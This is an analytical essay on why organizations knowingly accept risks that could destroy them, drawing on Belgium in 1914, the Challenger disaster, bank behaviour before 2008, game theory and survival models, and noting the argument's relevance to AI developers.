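# When organizations knowingly accept risks that could destroy them

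## What counts as knowingly risking an organization's end

Organizations sometimes take risks that their leaders understand could end them. In the 1960s, Boeing and IBM each staked the company on a single product, and armies and governments have taken such risks too. These choices are puzzling in light of the self-preservation argument, the common and sensible-sounding claim that an organization that wants to survive will refuse serious risks of its own ruin. The argument now matters for companies that develop artificial intelligence, since some of their leaders say the technology could destroy everyone, themselves included.

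Belgium took such a risk in August 1914. On 2 August the German government demanded free passage for its army across Belgium to France, and offered to guarantee the kingdom's possessions and independence in full once peace came. If Belgium resisted, Germany would treat it as an enemy and leave the future of the two states "to the decision of arms". The Belgian government refused the next day, saying that the German threat was an attack on Belgium's independence and that accepting would "sacrifice the honour of the nation" (both texts are in *German Request for Free Passage through Belgium, and the Belgian Response*). On 4 August King Albert told parliament that the fatherland was in danger and that the situation was the gravest since 1830, according to *Belgian King Makes Appeal*, a newspaper report from Brussels. About 750,000 German troops attacked a Belgian army of 220,000. Germany then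 repeated its offer, and Belgium refused again (*Germany's Renewed Request for Free Passage through Belgium, and the Belgian Response*). Germany occupied most of the country until 1918.

A case like this belongs to the subject if it passes three tests:

1. Records from the time show that the people who decided saw a real chance of ruin.
2. They had an alternative.
3. They went ahead anyway.

Ruin means the end of an organization as an independent body, through liquidation, conquest, dissolution or the death of its members. "The people who decided" are those with the authority to commit the organization. A decision can count even if the organization survives. Belgium survived the war as a state, but its refusal was still a gamble with its existence. The alternative doesn't have to be safe either. Prussia, along with other powers, had guaranteed Belgian neutrality under the treaties of 1839,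 so the Belgians had good reason to doubt a new guarantee from Berlin.

### Hard cases

Founding a start-up does not count as knowingly risking an organization's end, because no organization exists yet. The founder is risking savings and some years of work. This holds even though founders know that most start-ups fail and can easily look up the odds. *On the Mortality of Companies* plots survival for yearly cohorts of more than 500,000 new companies each, from 1994 on. A decision made later, once the company exists, can count. Suppose the company has enough revenue to carry on, or an offer from a buyer, but its board spends the remaining cash on a product that must succeed within the year for the company to survive. The decision counts if the board's papers show that it understood this.

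The Gates Foundation's plan to close in 2045 falls outside the subject, because the self-preservation argument concerns organizations that would rather go on existing. Bill Gates writes that the foundation's first charter, in 2000, already had a clause for closing several decades after the founders' deaths. The new date is earlier, and he expects the foundation to spend more than $200 billion by then. The plan meets every test if read literally, since the people in charge know the foundation will end and could have kept an endowment going indefinitely. But they are not gambling with its survival, because closing is part of how they intend the foundation to do its job. Gates told Fortune that spending sooner "allows us to be very ambitious".

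When executives hide a fraud from the board, whether the organization knowingly risked its end depends largely on who made its decisions. A board that never heard of the fraud can't have chosen to run the risk. The executives may know that exposure would destroy the firm, but the firm isn't theirs to risk, and it never considered the question as a body, so the case doesn't count as knowing. A case can count when there is no working board. DeLoach (2026), in *Enron, Blue Bell & FTX*, connects an $8 billion fraud with board oversight that did not exist. At a firm like that, the insiders make the decisions, and the case counts if their own messages show that they foresaw the collapse.

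A board that never asks about a danger may deserve blame for its inattention, but it hasn't knowingly accepted the risk. In a shareholder suit over the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that Boeing made by fitting larger engines to an older design, the judge wrote that no director had asked what the change meant for safety. The board's main concern, according to Cooley PubCo's *Caremark case survives challenge* (2021), was how quickly and cheaply the company could produce a competitor to Airbus's new model.

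The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is harder to judge than any of these. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold. Six months earlier Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the manufacturer Morton Thiokol, had warned his vice president for engineering of "a catastrophe of the highest order" (Letters of Note, *The result would be a catastrophe*, 2009). On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. In The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, Brian Russell, then a program manager at Thiokol, remembers the burden of proof as impossible: "Essentially, you have to show that it's going to fail."

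Although some people knew of the danger, the officials with final authority largely did not, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. After O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, NASA had placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall center, waived it six times in a row, and neither the constraint nor the waivers reached the top two levels of the launch review. The evening before the launch, a Marshall manager, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass Thiokol's worries upward. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched had they known all the facts.

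The managers in the middle did know about the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on their records and concluded that they had come to see it as normal. Engineers found erosion after a flight, fixed what they could, and the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan writes, in a passage quoted by Times Higher Education, that the working group's dominant belief was that the joints were "an acceptable risk". In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this habit to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and management at 1 in 100,000.

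The space shuttle's past successes were weak evidence that it was safe. Challenger's last flight was the program's 25th. If the engineers were right that each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of failure, the chance of 24 safe flights beforehand was 0.99^24, or about 79 percent. If management was right, it was nearly 100 percent. The 24 safe flights therefore did little to show which estimate was right, and managers who took them as proof of safety misjudged the risk rather than knowingly accepting it.

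Challenger is a borderline case of knowingly risking lives, but not a case of an organization knowingly risking its own end. Boisjoly feared for the crew, the vehicle and the launch pad, but he did not write that NASA or Thiokol might cease to exist. NASA went on flying and lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

### Why hindsight misleads, and what evidence helps

After a disaster, an investigator can find the one memo that proved right and wonder how anybody could have ignored it. But the people who received it didn't know it would prove right, and they read it alongside other warnings that came to nothing and reassurances that later accounts leave out.

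*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, recounts the commission's finding that managers "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard before the Challenger accident, and adds that this interpretation has dominated discussion ever since. That wording also covers managers who should have known of the hazard but did not. In *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that her first impression was of "amoral, calculating managers", and that she dropped it only after reading the underlying documents in the National Archives.

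People's later accounts don't prove what they knew at the time either. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" about the O-rings and that the launch review records would confirm it. The Rogers Commission searched several inches of those records and found no mention of the problem. People may also remember more foresight than they had. Months after Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914, its chief of staff, Conrad, said he had been "fully aware of the difficulty of the situation". That statement alone is weak evidence, but *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy* also quotes the minutes of the ministers' council that July. The ministers debated how a European war would probably go. Only the Hungarian prime minister, Tisza, urged them not to hurry. According to the same history, everyone present agreed to word the demands on Serbia so that Serbia could only reject them.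 The minutes are strong evidence that these men saw a European war as possible and had another course open to them. Further evidence is needed to show that they also saw the end of the monarchy as possible.

The best evidence is the minutes of the meeting where the decision was made, followed by other documents that were written before the outcome and can be shown to have reached the people who decided. Judges rely on minutes too. When shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, over their oversight of food safety, the minutes were the key documents, according to Bank Director's *When Board Minutes Become a Liability*. The court cited the board's failure to set up any system for monitoring the safety of its product. Strine (2024), a former chief justice of Delaware, advises companies that courts expect minutes to cover the material factors in a decision, and that it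 matters when the minutes were written. Minutes written weeks later can also be influenced by hindsight. Documents from the time can be written to impress the public. King Albert was rallying a nation, and his words deserve weight mainly because the government's private reply to Berlin had already described the same threat.

Hindsight also affects which cases are chosen. *Bet-the-company decisions* (Fralich, 2016) assembled 42 such decisions from prominent business media since 1980. Such a collection helps show what forms these bets take, but it is a poor guide to how often they succeed, because bets that ended undramatically are less likely to have made the news.

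### Whose ruin?

An organization can end while the people in it do well. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent of the disappearances, bankruptcy for 4.5 percent and liquidation for 3.5 percent. Shareholders who sell at a good price lose nothing when the company disappears, so this report does not count an agreed merger of that kind as ruin. Even in a bankruptcy, the losses are uneven. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, lenders may lose part of their loans, and the chief executive may soon have another job. The reverse also happens, as when Challenger's crew died and NASA survived. The self-preservation argument therefore depends on the premise that the organization's ruin would be terrible for the people who decide.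 Its other three premises concern knowledge, escape and control.

How far the damage spreads also matters. Private ruin, such as bankruptcy, falls only on the organization that took the risk, while a shared catastrophe destroys every competitor, whoever caused it. Suppose two firms each run a project with an independent 10 percent chance of disaster. If the disaster would be private, a firm that drops its project cuts its risk from 10 percent to zero. If either disaster would destroy both firms, each faces a 19 percent risk while both projects continue, and a firm that drops its project cuts its risk only by about half, to 10 percent.

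### Some game theory

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a venture has a 90 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 10 percent chance of ruin, which the owners count as a loss of 500. Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so it looks worth taking. If they count ruin as a loss of 1,000, the expected value is −10 and they should refuse. For a manager who shares fully in the gain but counts ruin as a loss of only 50, the expected value is 85, so the manager will be keen to go ahead. A firm that takes this gamble ten times has only a 35 percent chance of surviving.

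Persistent dangers can be measured by their hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate λ, the share of organizations surviving after time t is e^(−λt), and half are gone after about 0.69/λ. Daepp and colleagues found that the rate at which listed companies disappear is close to constant, so an old company is about as likely to disappear next year as a young one. One of their estimates is 5.8 percent a year, which gives a half-life of 12 years. Only 8 percent of disappearances were bankruptcies or liquidations, which puts the failure rate at about half a percent a year. If every disappearance under "other" or "unlisted" was also a failure, the rate would be 3 percent a year. A single decision with a 10 percent chance of ruin therefore carries as much risk as three and a half to more than twenty years of ordinary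 operation.

Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, but it can still leave every party badly off. In the three games below, two rivals each decide whether to hold back or press on. The numbers show what a player gets, from 5 (best) to 0 (ruin), and are the same for both players.

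| Game | Both hold back | Player presses alone | Player holds back alone | Both press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by pressing, whatever the rival does. Pressing yields 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival presses. So both press and get 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back. The 1 can be an expected value. For example, two firms in a price war might each have a one-in-five chance of driving out the other and taking a market worth 5, and otherwise close. Since they can't both win, both close in three cases out of five. Mutual ruin is the most likely result, but each firm still presses because holding back alone would mean certain ruin.

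Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. The payoffs of 0 and 1 are swapped from the prisoner's dilemma, so a collision is now worse than backing down. There are two equilibria in which one side presses and the other yields. A collision, where both press, is not an equilibrium, but it can still happen if each player thinks the rival will yield more than one time in three, because with these numbers a player with that belief does better by pressing.

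The stag hunt comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. It swaps the 3 and the 5 of the prisoner's dilemma, so a player wants to hold back as long as the rival does. Both holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both pressing. A player who thinks the chance of the rival holding back is below one in three will press, purely out of distrust. Believable reassurance can therefore prevent mutual ruin in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by pressing even when certain that the rival will hold back.

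## The argument that self-preservation restrains risk-taking, and how banks tested it

The self-preservation argument doesn't assume that leaders are wise or kind, or that anyone supervises them. They only have to look after themselves. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. The people who decide recognize the risk (the knowledge premise).
2. The organization's ruin is among the worst outcomes for those people (the stake premise).
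3. Declining the risky course leaves the organization clearly safer (the escape premise).
4. The organization can act on its wish to survive, and can stop partway (the control premise).

If all four premises hold, the organization will refuse to take serious risks of ruin. Some people use the same reasoning to argue that AI companies will never build something that could kill their own staff. If an organization takes such a risk, at least one premise must be false, but we can't tell which from the gamble alone. Restraint is harder to interpret, because a bank that stays out of a dangerous market may fear for its survival or may lack the staff to enter.

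The knowledge premise holds only if the people with authority have heard of the danger and think it likely enough to matter. An engineer's worry alone is not enough. Minutes in which those people treat the course as safe would refute the premise, as would proof that the warning never reached them, which happened at NASA before the Challenger launch.

The stake premise depends on what the deciders could gain as well as what they could lose. If an executive gains G when a venture succeeds and loses L when it ruins the firm, the venture is worth it to the executive whenever the chance of ruin is below G/(G + L). Someone who could gain $10 million or lose $90 million will accept a chance of ruin of up to 10 percent, which most people would call serious. Evidence that the deciders would stay rich even if the firm failed counts against the premise. So does evidence that they valued something above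 survival, as the Belgian government did in 1914.

The escape premise fails if refusing the risk is dangerous too. A firm that faces a 20 percent chance of ruin if it goes ahead and an 18 percent chance if it stays out has little reason to stay out, especially if going ahead is profitable. The control premise fails if the danger lies in contracts the firm has already signed, if subordinates can commit the firm on their own, or if nobody will buy the assets it wants to sell.

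Banks are a good test of this argument because they employ people solely to measure risk, and because they lend mostly borrowed money, so small losses can destroy them. Before 2008 some financial firms had $40 of debt for every dollar of their own capital. At that ratio, a fall of less than 3 percent in the value of its assets could wipe out a firm, according to Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*, a summary of the findings of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Congress had set up the commission to investigate the crash, and its interviews and documents can be used to check what bankers knew.

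### Greenspan's mistake

American bank supervisors had based their methods on the self-preservation argument. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that they relied heavily on banks' own risk management. They also supported Basel II, new international rules that would let a bank hold less capital if it had sophisticated models of its own risks. After the crash, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York blamed its supervisors' reluctance to tell banks what to do on a mistaken belief that "markets will always self-correct."

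Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve for 18 years, was the most influential holder of that belief. On 23 October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, he told Congress that people who had counted on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders, himself especially, were in a state of "shocked disbelief" (transcript in House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators*, 2010). When the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, asked where he had gone wrong, Greenspan answered that he had "made a mistake in presuming that the self-interest of organizations" made them the best protectors of their own shareholders. He said he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works and still didn't fully understand why it had happened.

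Greenspan had two reasons for his trust, and both were weaker than they looked. In his experience, a bank's loan officers knew far more about its borrowers than the best examiners at the Federal Reserve did. That may well be true, but both groups could still be badly wrong. He also told Waxman that he had seen forty years or more of evidence that his view worked exceptionally well. Yet he called the crisis a once-in-a-century event, and forty years without one are weak evidence about a danger that rare, just as 24 safe flights were weak evidence that the space shuttle was safe.

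His explanations of the crash point to two different premises. Part of the trouble was ignorance. The data in the banks' risk models generally covered only the previous two decades, which he called a period of euphoria, and investors trusted the ratings on mortgage securities without checking them. He also described lenders who thought they could create and sell those securities so fast that their shareholders' capital was never at risk. Such lenders had no reason to ask whether the loans were any good, because they believed that only somebody else's survival was at stake.

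Greenspan's remedy was to require firms that package loans into securities to keep a meaningful part of what they issue. The crash casts doubt on this idea. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, which were among the biggest losers, had assembled collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities made by pooling other debts and dividing the pool into slices of different risk. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, they had kept large amounts of the slices they thought safest because they believed their own models. They had a great deal at stake, but that could not restrain them when they did not see the danger.

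### Prince and the music

In July 2007, Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told a reporter that things would be complicated when the music stopped "in terms of liquidity", meaning when money became hard to raise. But "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and ..." he said, adding that Citigroup was still dancing (The Independent). He resigned that November, on the day Citigroup announced losses of $8 billion to $11 billion (Mother Jones, *Citi's Fallen Gurus Repent*). The bank later needed a bailout of more than $45 billion (Democracy Now!, *Fmr. Citigroup Execs Appear Before Financial Crisis Panel*).

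Prince was talking about loans to private-equity firms, which use them to buy companies, not mortgages (RealClearMarkets' *Commissioners Blast 2 Former Top Executives at Citigroup* (2010)). His remark sounds like a confession that he knew the risk and took it anyway, and he did foresee that this lending would end in some kind of trouble, but nothing in the remark suggests that he foresaw the end of Citigroup.

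Prince told the commission in 2010 that he had thought the mortgage securities that cost the bank billions posed "virtually no risk" (The Daily Beast's *Citigroup Execs*). He and Robert Rubin, a senior adviser to the bank, said they had learned belatedly that it held $43 billion in high-risk securities (Bruno, 2010, *Images of the day*). Prince also hadn't known until the end of his tenure how much Citigroup lent to companies that issued mortgages, which was as much as $7 billion at any one time (Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*).

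Prince had good reason to plead ignorance by then, so his word alone is weak evidence. Better evidence comes from the 2007 minutes of a supervisors' meeting at the New York Fed, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quoted at its hearing. According to the minutes, Citigroup's senior management, business lines and risk managers "did not fully appreciate the market risk" of the mortgage positions the bank had kept. The same sentence covers the private-equity loans, so Prince may have underestimated even the danger he joked about.

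People further down knew that many of the mortgages were bad. Richard Bowen, who ran a team of underwriters at a Citigroup mortgage unit, testified that a senior risk officer had changed large numbers of decisions from "turn down" to "approved". The commission found that Bowen had repeatedly taken his concerns to executives. Clayton Holdings, a firm that banks hired to check samples of mortgages, rejected 28 percent of those it reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007, and the banks accepted 39 percent of the rejects. Clayton rejected 42 percent of the mortgages it reviewed for Citigroup, and the bank accepted 31 percent of the rejects.

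These numbers show that banks knowingly bought poor loans, but not that anyone expected a bank to fail, since the banks were buying many of the loans to package and sell. Citigroup also had a safeguard meant to bring bad news to top executives. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), Prince said that on his first day as chief executive he had made the risk function independent of the business units, so that its pay no longer depended on their profits. That evidently wasn't enough. Citigroup is therefore a poor example of an organization knowingly accepting a risk of ruin, because its top executives probably didn't know about the risk.

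Prince's account of competition is more useful. He told the commission that Citigroup would have lost its bankers if it had opted out of the lending, and that he had asked regulators to step in. Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince Confirms That Risky Behavior Drives Out Prudent* (2010), a blog post that draws on a Wall Street Journal report, doubts that he did. If he was right about the bankers, refusing would have hurt Citigroup but not destroyed it, because it also had a very large consumer bank and a large international business. It would have made less profit and probably had a better chance of surviving. The escape premise therefore looks true for Citigroup, though perhaps not for Prince, since shareholders might have replaced a chief executive who let rivals take the business.

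At least one large firm, the investment company PIMCO, did get out. It ran one of the country's largest CDO management units and announced that it would take on no new deals, partly because mortgage quality was getting worse. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness* compares this decision with the response of a competitor, Maxim Group, whose chief operating officer called leaving a viable deal for moral reasons "a cop-out". Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later defaulted on interest payments, and the other six fell to junk ratings. PIMCO had a huge business elsewhere, so leaving was easier for it than it would have been for a firm that depended on these deals.

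The insurance company AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage CDOs. It began to cut back on new business around the time house prices peaked, but it still had to honor its existing contracts, which brought it to the brink of bankruptcy in 2008. AIG met only half of the control premise, because it could decide to stop but did so too late to make itself safe. Its retreat didn't make the market much safer either, because securities firms began to keep more of the risk from their own deals.

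### How much the bankers had to lose

The cleanest evidence that the prospect of personal loss restrains bankers is from the nineteenth century. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Shareholders in a failed national bank could owe money beyond what they had invested. Under the old common law, a wife's property largely passed to her husband, so his creditors could take it if his bank failed. New state laws then protected the property of women who married after the laws took effect. A banker who married just before his state's law could lose his wife's fortune as well as his own, while one who married just after could lose only his own.

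This is close to an experiment, because people rarely choose a wedding date based on bank regulation. Koudijs and colleagues found that banks run by men who had married after a law reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Men who married later were younger, which may have made them more reckless, but youth alone wouldn't explain why the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most.

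Bankers before 2008 also had fortunes at stake, at least on paper. Citigroup executives had to keep at least 75 percent of the company shares they received, a rule people there called the "blood oath". One of them, Todd Thomson, told CFO magazine that his entire net worth was in Citigroup stock. Richard Fuld, the head of Lehman Brothers, testified that he had never sold the vast majority of his shares and still owned 10 million of them. He said that "no one had more incentive to see Lehman Brothers succeed."

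Banks whose chief executives had interests closer to those of shareholders did no better in the credit crisis than other banks, and on some measures did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found this in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* by comparing chief executives' holdings and pay for 2006 at 95 banks with the banks' performance, including their stock returns from July 2007 to the end of 2008. If owning shares made executives careful, the banks whose chiefs owned the most should have done best. The chiefs hadn't sold ahead of the crash. They lost about $30 million each on average, and the median loss was about $5 million.

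There are at least two ways to reconcile this with the New England evidence. The modern bankers may not have seen the crash coming, in which case no amount of stock would have made them cautious about it. Their failure to sell supports this, because people who expect a collapse usually get their money out. Alternatively, stock may be the wrong kind of stake. Shareholders keep the gains but can lose no more than they invested, so a chief executive with a lot of stock may want the bank to take more risk than its creditors would like. The New England bankers who married before the laws could also lose property that had nothing to do with the bank, which made them careful.

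In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) disputed the idea that executives had lost everything. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns, which had to sell itself to a rival in March 2008, received about $1.4 billion in total from cash bonuses and share sales. The top five at Lehman, another investment bank, received about $1 billion. Both groups lost enormous sums in the crash, but they still made money overall because these payouts were well above the value of the shares they had held in 2000.

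Fuld's testimony and these totals can both be true. For a decision made in 2006, the relevant loss is what an executive still had at risk that year, and by that measure Fuld had an enormous stake. But the cash he had already taken out made ruin easier to bear. If the executive who accepts a 10 percent chance of ruin with $90 million to lose has already banked $60 million of it, only $30 million is left to lose, and the acceptable chance rises to 10/(10 + 30), or 25 percent. Each year the bets paid off also brought another bonus that nobody would take back. Bebchuk and colleagues argued that the executives' losses on paper can't rule out pay as a cause of the risk-taking, which seems right. They didn't claim to have proved that pay was the cause.

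### Whether competition makes banks riskier

A bank that closes loses its future profits as well as its capital. Economists call the present value of those profits its charter value, after the license that allows it to operate. Suppose a bank earns 10 a year and values each year's profit at 90 percent of the previous year's. Its profits from next year on are then worth 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 90 today. A gamble that adds 6 to this year's expected profit but carries a 10 percent chance of closure costs the bank an expected 0.1 × 90 = 9 in charter value, so it should refuse. If competition halves its annual profit to 5, the expected cost falls to 4.5 and the same gamble becomes attractive.

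Keeley (1990) tested for this effect in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*. The United States had insured bank deposits since the 1930s, which gave banks a reason to take risks with insured money, yet failures stayed rare until they surged in the 1980s. Keeley suspected that limits on competition had kept bank charters valuable, which made banks careful, until states began to loosen those limits. He estimated charter value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their book value, using data on large American bank holding companies from the 1970s and 1980s. Banks with more valuable charters held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, whose owners demand more from a bank they think might fail.

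Keeley's result fits the self-preservation argument well, but it is weaker evidence than the New England study because a well-run bank could have both a high market value and a low risk of failure without one causing the other. Keeley's evidence that charter values fell when states relaxed their rules partly addresses this problem, though states may have relaxed them partly because their banks were already changing.

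*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) develops the theory in full, using a model in which banks compete for deposits by offering higher interest, which reduces their future profits until gambling becomes worthwhile. Requiring banks to hold more of their own capital discourages gambling because they have more to lose today. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also lowers future profits and with them the charter value. The paper therefore recommends combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit rates. A bank close to failure has almost no charter value left to protect and so, in theory, little reason to avoid gambling, but *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) found that distressed banks mostly reduced their risks.

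Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. They argued that borrowers make much of the choice about how risky a loan is, so banks control that risk less directly than the earlier models assumed. Suppose a borrower can pick a safe project that returns 120 for certain, or a risky one that returns 123 with a probability of 80 percent and otherwise nothing. A borrower who owes the bank 105 keeps 15 from the safe project and expects 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 from the risky one, so the safe project is the better choice. If the borrower owes 110, the safe project leaves 10 and the risky one an expected 10.4, so the risky project is better. A bank with little competition can charge the higher rate and ends up with the riskier loan.

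The models disagree because they make different assumptions about who controls the risk and where banks compete. If banks choose their own gambles and compete mainly for deposits, competition makes them riskier. If borrowers choose the risk and banks compete mainly on loan rates, competition can make banks safer, although lower rates also leave a bank with less income from its good loans to cover the bad ones. Mortgage lenders before 2008 competed by lowering their standards, which neither model includes. Greenspan testified that pressure to supply more loans for packaging had caused standards for subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, to collapse from 2005 onward.

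Both models also leave out the loss of staff that Prince complained about. In the charter-value example, a bank that refuses the gamble gives up 6 this year but keeps its future business. If refusing also drives away bankers whose future work is worth 4, the bank gives up 10 by refusing, compared with an expected loss of 9 from gambling. It therefore takes the gamble, even though this makes it more likely to fail. Susan Bies, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, told the commission of a similar concern among regulators, that stricter rules for the banks the Fed supervised would put them at a disadvantage against mortgage lenders it didn't regulate.

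## Betting the company: when a gamble on survival is the better choice

A gamble that may destroy a company can still be good for its owners. Suppose a firm's value will fall to 60 if it changes nothing, but it could put everything into a new product, with an even chance of ending up worth 200 or nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100 on average, so owners who want the most valuable firm should take it, even though the firm would survive without it. Any chance of success above 60/200, or 30 percent, makes the gamble worth more than changing nothing, so these owners would accept a risk of ruin of almost 70 percent.

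How much a gamble's average payoff matters to an owner depends on what else the owner has. An investor with shares in a hundred such firms can expect about fifty of them to fail if they all gamble independently, but the survivors will be worth about 10,000 in total, compared with 6,000 if every firm had stood still. A founder whose whole fortune is in one firm might well refuse the same bet. For the investor, the stake premise is false because the ruin of one firm is a minor loss, though the escape premise is true because standing still is safer. But if a firm will probably fail by standing still, even someone who cared only about its survival would want it to gamble.

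Each additional bet can raise a firm's expected value while lowering its chance of survival. Suppose a firm makes ten bets, each with a 10 percent risk of ruin and a 30 percent gain in value if it succeeds. Each bet multiplies the firm's expected value by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so ten bets multiply it by 4.8. But the firm has only a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten bets and growing almost fourteenfold, and a 65 percent chance of ruin.

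Boeing spent its early decades making bets like these. Its chairman, Clairmont Egtvedt, told Time in 1954 that board meetings had once consisted mainly of accepting another contribution from the founder. In 1934 Congress forced the breakup of Boeing's parent group, leaving the company with less than $1 million in liquid assets. Boeing then gambled $650,000 on a prototype for an Army bomber contract. The prototype crashed during a demonstration, killing two pilots, and Douglas Aircraft won the main order. Boeing collected $350,000 in insurance and got a smaller order for 13 planes. The bomber became the B-17, and Boeing and other manufacturers built thousands of them during the Second World War.

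### Why firms that maximize profit almost surely fail

In Dutta and Radner's model (*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, 1999), a firm that maximizes profit is almost certain to fail eventually, while firms that behave in various other ways have some chance of lasting forever. This contradicts Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that firms that don't maximize profit tend to lose money and disappear, so the survivors must behave roughly like profit maximizers. If Friedman were right, value and survival would go together.

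The firm in the model holds a stock of capital that rises and falls with random earnings, and it fails when the stock reaches zero. Its head decides how much to pay out to the owners, and profit means the expected total of these payouts, with later ones discounted. The most profitable policy is to pay out nothing while the stock is below a certain ceiling and to pay out any excess immediately. Above the ceiling, a dollar kept as protection is worth less to the owners than a dollar paid out. Because the stock never grows past the ceiling, a long enough run of losses can always empty it, and such a run is certain to happen given unlimited time.

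For example, if a firm earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and its owners discount the future at 10 percent a year, the model gives a ceiling of about 57. When its reserve is at the ceiling, the firm is worth 100 to its owners and will last about 28 years on average.

A more cautious firm could start with the same reserve, pay out a steady 5 a year and keep the rest. Its chance of surviving forever is 1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s), or 76 percent, where m is average earnings, w the payout, y the starting reserve and s the variance of earnings (here 400). But this firm is worth only about 44 to its owners, less than half as much as the less cautious firm.

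The profit-maximizing firm fails because it has paid out money that would have carried it through the bad years, not because it makes wild bets. It takes its biggest risks when it is richest. As its capital nears zero, it becomes as careful as a firm that aims only to survive, and picks the action with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance.

Several assumptions produce this result:

- Every action open to the firm carries some risk.
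- An extra dollar kept in the firm adds less to its earnings than the market rate of interest, so hoarding costs the owners money.
- A firm that runs out of capital closes, because raising more would cost too much.
- The owners care only about the expected value of their payouts, and discount later ones.

The second assumption is essential because the owners would lose nothing by leaving the reserve in the firm if it could earn the full market rate there. The third is less restrictive than it looks. Dutta and Radner argue that if each rescue costs more than the last, the firm will eventually prefer to close. The result also doesn't specify how long failure takes. If the owners in the example discount the future at 5 percent instead of 10, the ceiling rises to about 84 and the average life to about 121 years, so few people deciding today would worry about failure.

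Their second result is that over a long time the profit maximizers die out, and most of the surviving firms are cautious. Investors will fund a cautious firm if it is productive enough to offer them the going rate of return without maximizing profit. The exception is a market where anyone can instantly copy the most productive firm, because only profit maximizers get funding there. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* adds another reason to doubt Friedman's argument. A firm with market power can outlast profit-maximizing rivals by doing something that hurts itself but hurts them more.

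This kind of selection gives the self-preservation argument some support, because it predicts that most old firms are careful. But it does little to restrain young firms, and there isn't much evidence for it. If careful firms made up a growing share of the survivors, old companies should disappear less often than young ones, but in Daepp and colleagues' data they don't. This test isn't decisive, because few of the companies that disappeared were known to have failed.

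People seem to value survival for its own sake. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014), subjects withdrew earnings from a fluctuating cash reserve and risked bankruptcy if they took too much. They moved decisively toward the most profitable policy when it also gave high odds of survival, but kept hoarding more cash than was profitable when profit and survival conflicted sharply. Ordinary dislike of risk can't explain this, because hoarding made their earnings more variable, as Oprea shows in a supplement. The experiment supports the idea that people who run a company will give up profit to keep it operating, at least when nobody else is demanding the money.

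### Boeing, IBM and Rolls-Royce

In May 1952, Boeing's president, William Allen, persuaded his board to commit $15 million, later $16 million, to a prototype jet that could become both an airliner and a military tanker. No customer had ordered either. Boeing was betting every penny it had, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Dash 80*, and the sum equaled the company's profits since the Second World War, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Introduced Air Travel*. Boeing's photo caption *Dash 80 Prototype in Flight* puts the cost at $13 million instead, while Time reported $20 million just before the first flight in 1954.

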